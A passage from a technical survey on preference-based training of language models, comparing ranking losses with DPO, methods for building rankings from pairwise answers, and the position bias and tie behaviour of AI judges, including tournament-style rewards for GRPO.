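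Tang and Feng's results for Llama 3 8B depended heavily on the choice of loss. GPT-4.1-mini judged answers on AlpacaEval, whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts.

| Data | Loss | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
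| Best and worst | Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
| Best of five | Plackett-Luce | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 3.5 |
| Best of five | Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 3.5 |
| Top two of five | Plackett-Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Top two of five | Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

Two thirds of the main result, the rise from 40.2% to 53.0%, comes from replacing DPO's loss with the Mallows loss on the same best-and-worst pairs. Using the top two of five adds another 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.4, assuming the two results are independent. On Arena-Hard, using the top two adds only 0.7 points to the Mallows result on pairs, well within the margin of error.

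Response length explains some of the remaining lead over DPO. The best method beats DPO by 12.8 points on raw win rate but by only 0.7 on length-controlled win rate. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9%, the best method 25.8%, and the Mallows loss on best-and-worst pairs 27.4%. The pattern varies between models. After length control, the top-two Mallows method still led DPO by 6 points on Mistral but trailed it by 2.4 points on Gemma. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it led DPO by 1.6 points on Gemma.

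### When many responses tie

GraphDPO's experiments used answers that a program can check. For the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500, each answer was either right or wrong. For the programming test APPS, the researchers ordered programs by the share of hidden tests they passed. During training, the language model wrote eight responses per prompt for every method in the table.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
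|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.05% | 82.70% | 68.35% |
| PRO | 88.82% | 82.30% | 68.84% |
| LiPO | 89.65% | 85.40% | 68.96% |
| GraphDPO | 92.42% | 87.40% | 72.93% |

The version of PRO in this experiment is GraphDPO without its treatment of ties, so it is essentially ranking DPO. It beat DPO trained on just the best and worst responses by 1.8 and 0.5 points on two tests and lost by 0.4 points on the third. Using all eight responses in a strict order therefore made little difference.

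A strict ranking harms training when most of its order is arbitrary. Suppose three of eight answers are correct and five are wrong. A strict ranking must still put the five wrong answers in some order, and the joint loss then trains the model to fit that order. At the start of training, this loss raises the implied rewards of two wrong answers. GraphDPO lowers the implied rewards of all five wrong answers equally and raises those of all three correct answers equally.

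With two responses per prompt, GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%. This 2.1-point gap must come from ties or chance, because the two losses are identical when one response in a pair beats the other. Ties would have been common, because the starting model answered 81% of questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy gives two right or two wrong answers at least 69% of the time. With eight responses the gap was 3.7 points, so more than half of GraphDPO's advantage was already present with only two. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

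Liu and colleagues argue that rankings with more levels of quality also help. On APPS, GraphDPO improved on the original model by 16.8 points for prompts in the "two-level" group, 25.9 for those with three levels, and 36.2 for those with four or more, though the last group has only 13 prompts. The paper puts 329 of the 400 prompts in the two-level group but says that only 47% of the 400 had two or more levels, so this group must also include prompts on which all eight original programs scored the same. If the model always passes or always fails a problem, there may be little to improve or little chance of improving it, whichever loss is used. The trend therefore doesn't show that the extra levels caused the larger gains.

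### Longer lists and wrong labels

More responses per prompt often help, but generating and processing them takes more compute. Without reference solutions, GraphDPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% with two responses per prompt to 92.0% with four, but only to 92.4% with eight. Haldar and colleagues also found that both ranking DPO and f-RPO improved as they ranked more responses per prompt, but they did not reduce the number of prompts to compensate. Lee, Yi and Oh's experiments, described earlier, did not compensate for the extra responses either.

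Ranking more of the responses in the same list made no clear difference in Tang and Feng's experiment. With five responses per prompt, models trained with their Mallows method won 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons when training used only the best response, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the full order. All four results are within about one standard error of each other. The researchers suggest that the lower places are harder to order and may add noise. This fits the evidence from consumer rankings, but the differences here are too small to confirm it. Training took 3.5 hours in each case because the model had to process all five responses anyway.

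Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong training labels. They trained models on rankings of four responses from UltraFeedback and measured agreement with the correct rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. With clean labels, DPO on chosen and rejected responses scored slightly higher than ranking DPO on the 0.6B model (0.298 against 0.288) but lower on the 8B model (0.316 against 0.362). The 8B scores mean that ranking DPO ordered 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for DPO on chosen and rejected responses.

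The researchers then corrupted every training ranking by moving a lower-ranked response to first place. DPO's result fell to 0.036 on the small model and 0.039 on the large one, while ranking DPO still scored 0.119 and 0.103. The robust version, with ρ at 0.05, reached 0.154 and 0.146. A ranking is partly protected against this kind of error because moving one of four responses to the top leaves at least three of the six implied pairs correct. A chosen-and-rejected pair depends much more on the response in first place. Few real datasets would have a wrong winner on every prompt, though. When the researchers instead swapped the two closest neighbours in every ranking, ranking DPO did worse than DPO on the small model and better on the large one.

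In a further experiment, the language model generated new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust correction, going from two responses per prompt to four brought no clear benefit. The share of test prompts on which the reward model ranked the trained model's response above the starting model's stayed at 61.7% for the small model and fell from 67.2% to 65.6% for the large one. With the correction, four responses did slightly better than two, but the correction also improved results with two. Wu and colleagues conclude that longer lists add ranking errors as well as information.

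### Which gains survive equal budgets

Judging by Haldar and colleagues' results, the joint loss keeps a small advantage when the rankings and the number of updates are equal. The advantage is about as small as the theory of splitting predicts, and the robot study was too noisy to confirm it or rule it out. In Haldar and colleagues' experiment, ranking DPO also processed a quarter as many response texts per update as ordinary DPO, because ordinary DPO evaluated each response once for every pair it belonged to. Grouping the pairs by prompt would remove that difference too.

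Ranking's advantage over best-and-worst pairs is less reliable. Both methods start from the same generated and labelled responses, but the ranking method then trains on more of them. Tang and Feng report that their top-two Mallows method matched DPO with about 40% of the training data. At their reported speeds, training would take about 1.4 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO. Their method therefore needs fewer prompts and labels but saves hardly any training time, and much of the saving may come from the Mallows loss.

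GraphDPO's lead of roughly five points over DPO is the strongest result among experiments that compared methods using the same number of responses and labels. It supports not comparing responses that are equally correct. However, the labels on the two mathematics tests only marked answers as right or wrong, so GraphDPO learned from those two groups without any finer ranking.

None of these language-model experiments compared rankings with ordinary pairs using the same number of responses. Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, for a total of 320,000. That many responses could have supplied pairs for 160,000 prompts, but their DPO baseline used only two responses per prompt from the original 64,000 and discarded the other 192,000 responses. This baseline is realistic for a developer who already has five scored responses per prompt. A developer deciding what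 to collect would also need a test using the 160,000 pairs, labeled by people if people will provide the labels in practice.

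## Building a ranking from pairwise answers

Annotators can sort responses into a full ranking using only pairwise comparisons, as raters did with the medical images described earlier. Sorting four responses takes at most five questions, while comparing every pair takes six, and the saving grows quickly with N. But many of the preferences in such a ranking are inferred from other answers, so they add labels without adding information, and one wrong answer can produce several wrong labels.

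### Binary insertion by hand

Binary insertion is a simple way to build a ranking from pairwise answers, adding one response at a time. The annotator compares the new response with the one in the middle of the ranking, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until only one place is left.

Suppose an annotator would rank the four responses about the sky A, B, C, D, and the interface starts with A and C:

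1. A against C: A wins, so the ranking is A, C.
2. B against A: A wins.
3. B against C: B wins, so the ranking is A, B, C.
4. D against B: B wins.
5. D against C: C wins, so the ranking is A, B, C, D.

The annotator preferred A to B and B to D, so A ranks above D without a direct comparison. If the annotator had preferred B to A in the second question, the third would have been unnecessary.

Ranking eight responses by binary insertion takes at most 17 questions: one to place the second response, up to two each for the third and fourth, and up to three each for the remaining four. Comparing every pair takes 28. Since a yes/no answer provides at most one bit, no method can rank N responses in fewer than log2(N!) questions on average when all orders are equally likely.

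| Responses | All pairs | Binary insertion, at most | Binary insertion, average | log2(N!) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 531 | 525 |

Asking fewer questions doesn't make each answer more informative. If different people answer the questions and the four responses are equally good, 4.7 answers give exactly as much information as 4.7 separate comparisons. If one person answers every question from a single fixed impression of each response, their answers produce the ranking they would have given if they had seen all four responses on one screen. Under Plackett-Luce, that ranking gives as much information as 3.83 comparisons.

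### Wrong and circular answers

Suppose seven responses are already in the right order and an eighth is better than all of them. The annotator first compares it with the response in fourth place. If they wrongly prefer the old response, the search moves to the lower half and never returns to the upper half. Even if every later answer is correct, the best response ends up fifth, so one wrong answer has put four pairs in the wrong order.

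Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It!*, proved a limit on this kind of damage for Quicksort, which compares every item with one chosen at random, then sorts the winners and losers separately in the same way. They measured damage by adding up how many places each item is from its true position. This total is at most twice the sum of the true distances in rank between the items in each wrongly answered pair. The mistake above involves two responses that are four places apart, so the limit is eight. The damage is also eight, because one response is four places too low and four others are each one place too high.

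Under Bradley-Terry, such large mistakes are rare because annotators seldom misjudge responses that are far apart. With this model, quicksort also puts any two items in the right order as often as a direct comparison would, even if it never compares them. Maystre and Grossglauser take this result from Ailon. Quicksort's inferred labels are therefore as accurate as direct ones on average, but their errors come in clusters.

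Circular preferences are harder to deal with because no ranking matches them. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to D and D to A, and the interface first compares each new response with the last one in the ranking, the result depends on which pair comes first. Starting with A and B gives the ranking A, B, D, starting with B and D gives B, D, A, and starting with D and A gives D, A, B. Each time, two answers determine the order, and the annotator never makes the comparison that would contradict it. Collecting answers for all three pairs would reveal the circle.

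Repeating questions reduces errors but can cancel out any saving in the number of answers needed. If annotators are wrong 10% of the time, five answers have a 59% chance of all being correct. Asking two people each question, and a third when they disagree, raises that chance to 87% but takes an average of about 11 answers instead of five.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, calculated the minimum cost of noise for long lists. If each answer is wrong with probability p, a reliable ranking takes

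1/I + 1/((1 − 2p) × log2((1 − p)/p))

times as many questions as it would with perfect answers. Here I = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the information in one answer, in bits. Roughly speaking, the first term is the cost of finding each item's place and the second is the cost of checking it against its neighbours. At 10% errors the factor is 2.28. If the 73% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on summaries reflected only independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 16% of the time, and the factor would be 3.4.

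The repeated answers must have independent errors, so it is better to ask someone new than the same person again. Another option is to sort the whole list several times. On three datasets, Maystre and Grossglauser found that this did as well as more complicated ways of choosing pairs, and much better than choosing them at random.

A tie option avoids forced guesses between nearly equal responses, since a guess about one pair can determine the order of several others. After a tie, binary insertion can put the new response on the same level as the old one and stop, which also saves questions. But a mistaken tie also affects other pairs, because the new response takes on all the wins and losses of that level.

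### Several labels from each answer

Two robotics papers used inferred pairs to train reward models. The first, *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023), introduced SeqRank. Annotators watch short clips of a robot's movements and compare each new clip with one they have already seen, which is the previous clip in the sequential version and the best clip so far in the root version.

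For example, suppose four clips rank A, B, C, D from best to worst but arrive in the order C, D, B, A. The root version asks about C and D, then B and C, then A and B, and these three answers determine the order of all six pairs. The sequential version asks about C and D, then B and D, then A and B, which determines the order of only four. Over many random orders, the sequential version yields about 1.39 labels per answer and the root version about 2. Both versions need only one new clip per question, while separate pairs need two.

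The researchers tested SeqRank on simulated robots, using simulated annotators who never made mistakes, and gave each method the same number of answers. On five walking, running and hopping tasks, the root version's average reward was 29.0% higher than with separate pairs. Without one of these tasks, in which a four-legged robot learned to walk, the gain would be about 13%. On six tasks with a robot arm, the root version raised the average success rate from 66% to 82%, a relative gain of 25.0%. The sequential version gained 10.3% on the first group of tasks and 1.2% on the robot arm tasks.

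In tests with 35 people, both versions also led to higher rewards than separate pairs. On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants gave the root version 3.93, the sequential version 3.00 and separate pairs 2.20. They said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite so far. The same might be true of long texts, since the annotator would have only one new response to read.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used binary insertion, with ties, to build complete rankings. By default, their method (LiRE) starts a new list after every 100 answers. It then splits the lists into pairs, which gives about 11 labels per answer. However, 500 answers cover only about 240 clips this way, compared with 1,000 when each answer is about a separate pair.

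With 500 simulated answers, LiRE's average success rate on eight robot-arm tasks was 75%, compared with 40% for a standard reward model trained on separate pairs. But LiRE also changed the formula for preferences. It makes a clip's chance of winning its reward divided by the sum of the two rewards, without the exponentials in the usual Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers tested the two changes separately on four of the tasks:

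| Average success rate | Usual formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 30% | 49% |
| Ranked lists | 40% | 73% |

Ranked lists added 10 points with the usual formula and 24 with the linear one. Across all eight tasks with the usual formula, the lead of lists over pairs grew with training, from 46% versus 40% after 300 passes through the data to 75% versus 57% after 5,000.

Inferred labels helped even though a reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C, so the extra label can only push the scores of A and C further apart. The gain may come from this push, from the additional training steps, or from binary insertion's choice of pairs. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

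When the researchers reversed up to 30% of the answers in tests on two tasks, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of separate pairs. In a small human test, one of the researchers gave 200 answers per method for a single task, and lists beat pairs by 91% to 43% with the linear formula.

In another test on two robot tasks, one list built from all 500 answers worked better than several shorter ones. Any two clips could be compared because they all showed the same task. Long lists are less practical for language models, because annotators can only rank responses to the same prompt, and a list of that length would need roughly 90 responses to one prompt.

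### Choosing pairs on a fixed budget

A project that aims to estimate scores can collect answers for only the most informative pairs, without inferring answers for the rest. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, used a simulation to compare several ways of doing this. They gave 100 items normally distributed true values and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with those values. The simulated annotators could declare ties, which were most common between similar items.

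Some of the methods used a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs competitors with similar running scores in each round. The researchers' own version, Swiss InfoGain, starts with random pairs, then chooses pairs by p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning. The method drops pairs with a nearly certain winner and stops when no informative pairs remain.

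With about 550 comparisons, only the full Swiss methods consistently beat random pairs fitted with Bradley-Terry. A method that used random pairs for the first half and Swiss rounds for the second did not beat them consistently. Comparing all 4,950 pairs once gave a correlation of about 0.96, and the other methods did about as well with that many comparisons. Swiss InfoGain exceeded that correlation with fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with Bradley-Terry overtook it only after more than 17,500 comparisons.

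A better choice of pairs can't fully explain a sevenfold reduction in comparisons. At the win rates the paper quotes, p(1 − p) averages about 0.17 for random pairs, so a perfectly balanced pair gives only about as much information as 1.5 random ones. Part of the advantage may come from a weak baseline, because the Bradley-Terry fit takes 20 small steps towards the best scores, which is probably too few when comparisons are scarce.

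### Choosing pairs for language models

Pairs of closely matched responses are good for estimating scores but can be bad for DPO. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models answered each prompt, and a reward model that estimated its uncertainty selected two of the responses. An AI judge labelled the pair, and the reward model learned from each batch before selecting the next. The researchers then used the finished datasets to train a separate reward model and to train a chat model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the chat model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

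| Pair selected for each prompt | Responses judged | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

Selecting the pair with the largest plausible difference worked about as well as judging all 30 responses and keeping the best and worst. With DPO, training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for large differences worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse for DPO than choosing pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences give a less noisy training signal.

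*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. Its method selected the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. Win rates were no better overall than with random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The method did prevent some training runs from badly damaging the general abilities of one small model, Gemma-2B. The two studies may disagree because Oh and colleagues drew all responses from the model they were training, which probably gave fewer large differences to choose from than a pool of 30 models.

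### The cost of waiting

Adaptive questions cause little delay when one annotator answers them all, because the interface can show the next pair immediately. If different people answer, each must wait for the previous person's answer. At seven minutes per comparison of long answers, ranking four responses with five successive questions takes 35 minutes, while six people could judge all six pairs in seven minutes, so saving one comparison is hardly worth the delay. With eight responses, 17 successive questions take about two hours but save 11 comparisons. Annotators can work on other prompts while they wait, so the delay affects when each ranking is finished more than how much they are paid.

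A project can avoid waiting for answers by choosing informative pairs before labeling starts. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate many responses per prompt and use the responses' features to work out which comparisons should most improve the model trained with DPO. Annotators can then label all the pairs in one batch. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's comparisons, this method used labels more efficiently than common ways of selecting pairs.

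An annotator who sorts four responses by comparing pairs, and remembers them well, reads only four texts and provides the same information as a ranking, with just two texts on the screen at a time. If different people compare the pairs, each has to read both responses, so the total reading increases. A project that only needs training pairs for DPO may not need a ranking. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, training on one well-chosen pair per prompt worked as well as training on the best and worst of 30 responses, but the project had to generate all 30 and update a reward model between batches.

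## How AI judges handle pairs and lists

An AI judge can rank 15 responses in one call, while comparing every pair takes at least 105 calls. In a test on antenna designs and in a simulation, lists produced about as accurate an order as pairs with much less work, but neither test used ordinary chat responses. List prompts can also fail badly, and some judges have ranked the first text they saw in last place most of the time. Pair prompts have position bias too, but a developer can balance it by showing each pair in both orders.

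### The two prompts

Developers often run pair prompts, such as the MT-Bench one described earlier, in both orders. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, had language models write texts at five levels of a quality such as humour or formality. They then asked a judge, GPT-4.1, which of two texts showed more of that quality. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results:

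s(i, j) = ½ × [J(i, j) + 1 − J(j, i)].

Here J(i, j) is 1 if the judge sees text i first and chooses it, 0 if it chooses j, and 0.5 for a tie. If the judge chooses i in both orders, s is 1. If it chooses whichever text comes first, s is 0.5, the same as for a tie, even though the judge picked a winner each time. A text's total against the other four determines its place in the ranking.

With a list prompt, the judge sees all the responses and ranks them in a complete order. The prompt in *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has four parts: instructions for balancing conflicting requirements, an example from a human expert, a table of the items, and the requirements to apply.

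Judging all 105 pairs of 15 responses in both orders takes 210 calls, while ranking them as a list takes one. The difference in how much the judge reads is smaller, because each pair call contains only two responses. Judging each pair in just one order takes 105 calls and shows the judge 210 responses in total, 14 times as many as the list does. Sorting the responses by binary insertion, with one call per comparison, would need at most 45 calls, made one after another.

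### Where lists matched pairs

Li and colleagues had an AI judge rank 15 curves showing how efficiently an antenna radiates at different frequencies. The requirements might call for high efficiency in one band and almost none in the bands around it. The researchers measured how closely each method's order matched a reference ranking.

| Prompt | Calls | Rank correlation | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
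| List | 1 | 0.864 | 98 seconds | $0.02 |
| Pairs | 105 | 0.854 | 2,545 seconds | $0.47 |

The two correlations are effectively equal. When the researchers shuffled the list five times, the list prompt's correlation averaged 0.851 with a standard deviation of 0.011, about the same as the gap between the methods. The 105 calls covered each pair in only one order, so position bias may have lowered the pairwise correlation. It is unclear whether people or an AI judge produced the reference ranking. Elsewhere in the paper, the term means a ranking that an AI judge made from a list, which would favour the list prompt.

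The time saving applies when the pair calls run one after another. Each call took about 24 seconds, so a developer who ran all 105 at once could finish before the list ranking finished, though the list would still cost less.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues compared AI judges' list rankings with human rankings for 30 sets of requirements. The average correlation was 0.83 for GPT-5, 0.82 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.80 for GPT-5 mini. These judges could work from numbers and explicit requirements, which are easier to apply consistently than a judgment about which explanation of the sky is better.

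In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated ranking 1,000 texts by how biased their wording was. Each text had a true score from 1 to 1,000. The simulated judge, which was not an AI model, ordered two texts correctly about 80% of the time when their scores differed by 90. They counted ranking a list of ten texts as five pairwise comparisons because the list contains five times as much text as a pair.

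The best list method split the texts into lists of ten three times. Judging the resulting 300 lists cost as much as 1,500 pairwise calls and produced a ranking that had a 0.93 correlation with the true one. Pairwise comparison reached 0.92 with 12,000 calls, at eight times the cost.

That comparison overstates the advantage of lists, because the last several thousand pairwise calls added little accuracy. A pairwise method that stopped comparing texts near the top and bottom reached 0.89 with 4,759 calls. The list method cost about a third as much as this method and was still more accurate. When the comparisons implied by each list were counted individually, lists did worse than pairs for the same number of comparisons. This is expected, because pairs taken from one ranking overlap. The simulated judges could misjudge particular texts, but a text's position in the list did not influence them.

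### When the first text finishes last

Before choosing pairs, Labroo and colleagues tried list prompts with two other judges, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Each list contained five texts in random order, so the text shown first would finish last 20% of the time if position had no effect.

| What the judge ranked | Lists | Llama 70B: first text last | Qwen 72B: first text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 75 | 38.7% | 66.7% |
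| Persuasiveness | 75 | 16.0% | 37.3% |
| Humour, persuasiveness varying at random | 75 | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Persuasiveness, humour varying at random | 75 | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Humour, persuasiveness held constant | 375 | 38.9% | 72.5% |
| Persuasiveness, humour held constant | 375 | 20.5% | 48.3% |

Six of the twelve figures are far above chance. Qwen's 4.0% is well below it, so Qwen's bias changed direction from one task to another. A fixed correction for first-position bias would therefore be unreliable.

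Part of the effect may come from judges starting their answers with the first text they saw. They wrote their rankings from lowest to highest, so this would rank that text lowest. Asking for rankings from highest to lowest would test this explanation, because the first text should then tend to rank highest.

Having the judge rank the same list in several random orders spreads position bias across all the responses. Ranking 15 responses in five random orders takes five calls and shows the judge 75 responses, about a third as many as comparing every pair once. For AI-ranked training data such as Nectar, shuffling would prevent position bias from consistently favouring one model, but the individual rankings would still contain errors.

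Li and colleagues found much less sensitivity to order, perhaps because they used newer judges or because antenna curves are easier to rank than jokes. But newer judges don't always give better feedback with lists than with pairs. In the robot study described earlier, robots trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's rankings of images did no better than robots trained on its pairwise comparisons.

### Position bias in pairs

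The order of two responses can largely determine which one an AI judge picks, whereas people's scores for translations shifted only slightly with what else was on the screen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OSCAR* that when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B saw the same two responses in both orders, it chose whichever came first in more than 99% of judgments.

Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. If two responses differ by 1 in Bradley-Terry score, an unbiased judge would prefer the better one 73% of the time. Suppose a biased judge is equally sensitive to quality but picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time. The biased judge would prefer the better response 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average is 60%,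 which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.39.

For responses of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the apparent sensitivity by about

1 − D²,

where D is the chance that the judge chooses the first of two equally good responses minus the chance that it chooses the second. In the example, D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. Liu and colleagues tested the formula by estimating judges' position bias on one set of prompts and their sensitivity on another. Across the 15 judges for which they could calculate the shrinkage, it was within about 3% of the prediction on average.

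Their correction adds position to the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds that the first response wins become

γ × (score of the model shown first − score of the model shown second) + β + adjustments for length and model family.

The number γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and β is its preference for the first position. In the example above, γ is 1 and β is 2.2. The family adjustment allows for judges that favour responses from related models. A developer can estimate β only if the dataset records which response came first as well as which one won.

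With a single judge, shrinking all the differences usually leaves the order of the models unchanged. The correction matters more when a project combines several judges and gives more weight to the more sensitive ones. On MT-Bench, the combined verdicts ranked claude-v1 first without the position term. Adding the term moved GPT-4 to first, and the corrected order matched human votes.

Correcting for position bias can't recover a preference that is absent from the judge's verdicts. The DeepSeek judge's estimated sensitivity on new prompts was zero even after Liu and colleagues made this correction.

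### Arena-Hard's five verdicts

Under Arena-Hard's pair prompt, the judge writes its own answer and then compares the two responses with it. It chooses one of five verdicts: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better or B significantly better. It judges each pair twice, once with each response first.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that the benchmark counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. If the judge finds model X's response significantly better in one order and declares a tie in the other, X gets 3.5 wins out of 4, or 87.5%. If strong preferences counted only once, as in Cohere's evaluations, X would get 1.5 out of 2, or 75%.

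Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same responses from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini several times on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score moved by only about one point between runs, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other.

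Close calls were the least stable. Running the judge again changed 43% of verdicts that had been ties and about 5% of those with the strongest preferences. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal overall scores, so a less even match would probably give more stable verdicts. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancel in the overall score, but if a developer uses the verdicts as training labels, a fifth of those labels might differ on another run.

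An AI judge can be wrong even when its verdict is decisive. On one programming prompt, the judge decisively preferred a program that failed all three examples in the question over one that passed all three. It reversed its verdict when the comparison was later repeated.

Yorke also tested a shorter prompt under which the judge gave only a verdict, without an explanation. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while the share of outcomes that changed on a repeat fell to 5.6%. The shorter prompt also dropped several other instructions, including one to write an answer first, so the missing explanation may not have caused these changes. The ties include prompts on which the judge favored opposite answers by equal amounts in the two orders, so stronger position bias could account for some of the increase. Without human labels, Yorke could not test which prompt gave the more accurate verdicts.

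### Judges that call almost everything a tie

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* compared 12 AI judges with people on 13,952 pairs of arguments, separately for logic, rhetoric and how much each argument would help resolve a disagreement. One of the 12 was the judge mentioned earlier that called most pairs a tie. The table shows how often people and two of the judges declared a tie.

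| Who judged, and with which prompt | Logic | Rhetoric | Resolving disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.4% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B, basic prompt | 80.6% | 55.4% | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B, detailed criteria | 92.1% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B, three worked examples | 1.0% | 1.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama 70B, basic prompt | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 70B, three worked examples | 3.8% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

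The worked examples showed one win for A, one win for B and one tie. With them, Mistral-7B almost never declared a tie on logic or rhetoric, but it chose B in 94.6% of comparisons on logic and A in 85.3% on rhetoric. People chose A and B about equally often. Swapping the order of the arguments and averaging the results would have turned many of these wins back into ties.

Measuring only how often a judge agrees with people would miss this failure. With the examples, Mistral-7B's agreement with people rose from 27% to 39%, averaged over the three qualities, but the correlation between scores based on its answers and scores based on people's answers fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Its earlier ties gave no information about which argument was better, and the wins it added with the examples mostly reflected position.

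A judge can produce a useful ranking without matching the human tie rate. Llama 70B, when given examples, declared very few ties, yet its scores had the highest correlation with people's, at 0.48. All 12 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their tie rates may be a poor guide to those of current models.

### Rewards from groups of responses

Ranking several responses has become useful in reinforcement learning because a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), already generates them in groups. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and each receives a reward. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage:

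advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the advantages, so relative feedback doesn't need an absolute zero here. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation, derives from the formula above that ranking errors push training in the wrong direction. The harm depends on which responses are misranked. Swapping the best two of eight responses still leaves both above average, while swapping the best and worst rewards the worst response.

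*RRC* (2026) describes a method in which a judge compares each response with the same reference response, and the reward is the judge's probability of preferring the new response. This takes N calls for N responses, but if every response easily beats the reference, their rewards will be almost identical. The judge can also score each response directly, but *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) argues that biases and instability make raw scores a poor reward, and compares responses in the group with each other instead.

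The most thorough comparison is a round robin, in which the judge compares every response with every other. Suppose the judge consistently ranks four responses in the order A, B, C, D. After six calls, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The number of calls grows too quickly for large groups, so *ArenaRL* (2026) uses the round robin as the standard for testing four tournament formats that need fewer calls. With 16 responses, a round robin needs 120 calls per prompt, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

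*Reasoning Arena* (2026) reduces the number of calls by choosing three opponents for each new response. It is meant for cases where automatic correctness checks don't provide a useful reward. The tournament runs while the language model is still writing:

1. The first few responses to finish meet those that have already arrived, which gives an initial leaderboard based on win rates.
2. Each later response meets the current best, median and worst responses, which takes three judge calls.
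3. The results update the leaderboard, so the next response may face different opponents.
4. Once all the responses have arrived, the tournament results supply their rewards, and GRPO turns these into advantages.

The second response has only one possible opponent and the third has two, so the total is 3(N − 2) calls for groups of three or more. For 16 responses, that is 42 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge can also start before the slowest response is finished. But this method gives less evidence about some responses. One that never becomes the best, median or worst has only three results, so with win-or-lose verdicts its win rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

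| Judge calls per prompt | 4 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, both orders | 12 | 240 | 4,032 |
| Every pair once | 6 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Three opponents per new response | 6 | 42 | 186 |
| One reference response | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| One list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*RankBuffer* (2026) stores some earlier responses to each prompt as a ranked scale and places new responses on it. Each pass through the data can add one response beyond each end, which extends the scale if the language model improves. The new responses then receive evenly spaced rewards from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best. For the four responses above, the rewards are 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1.

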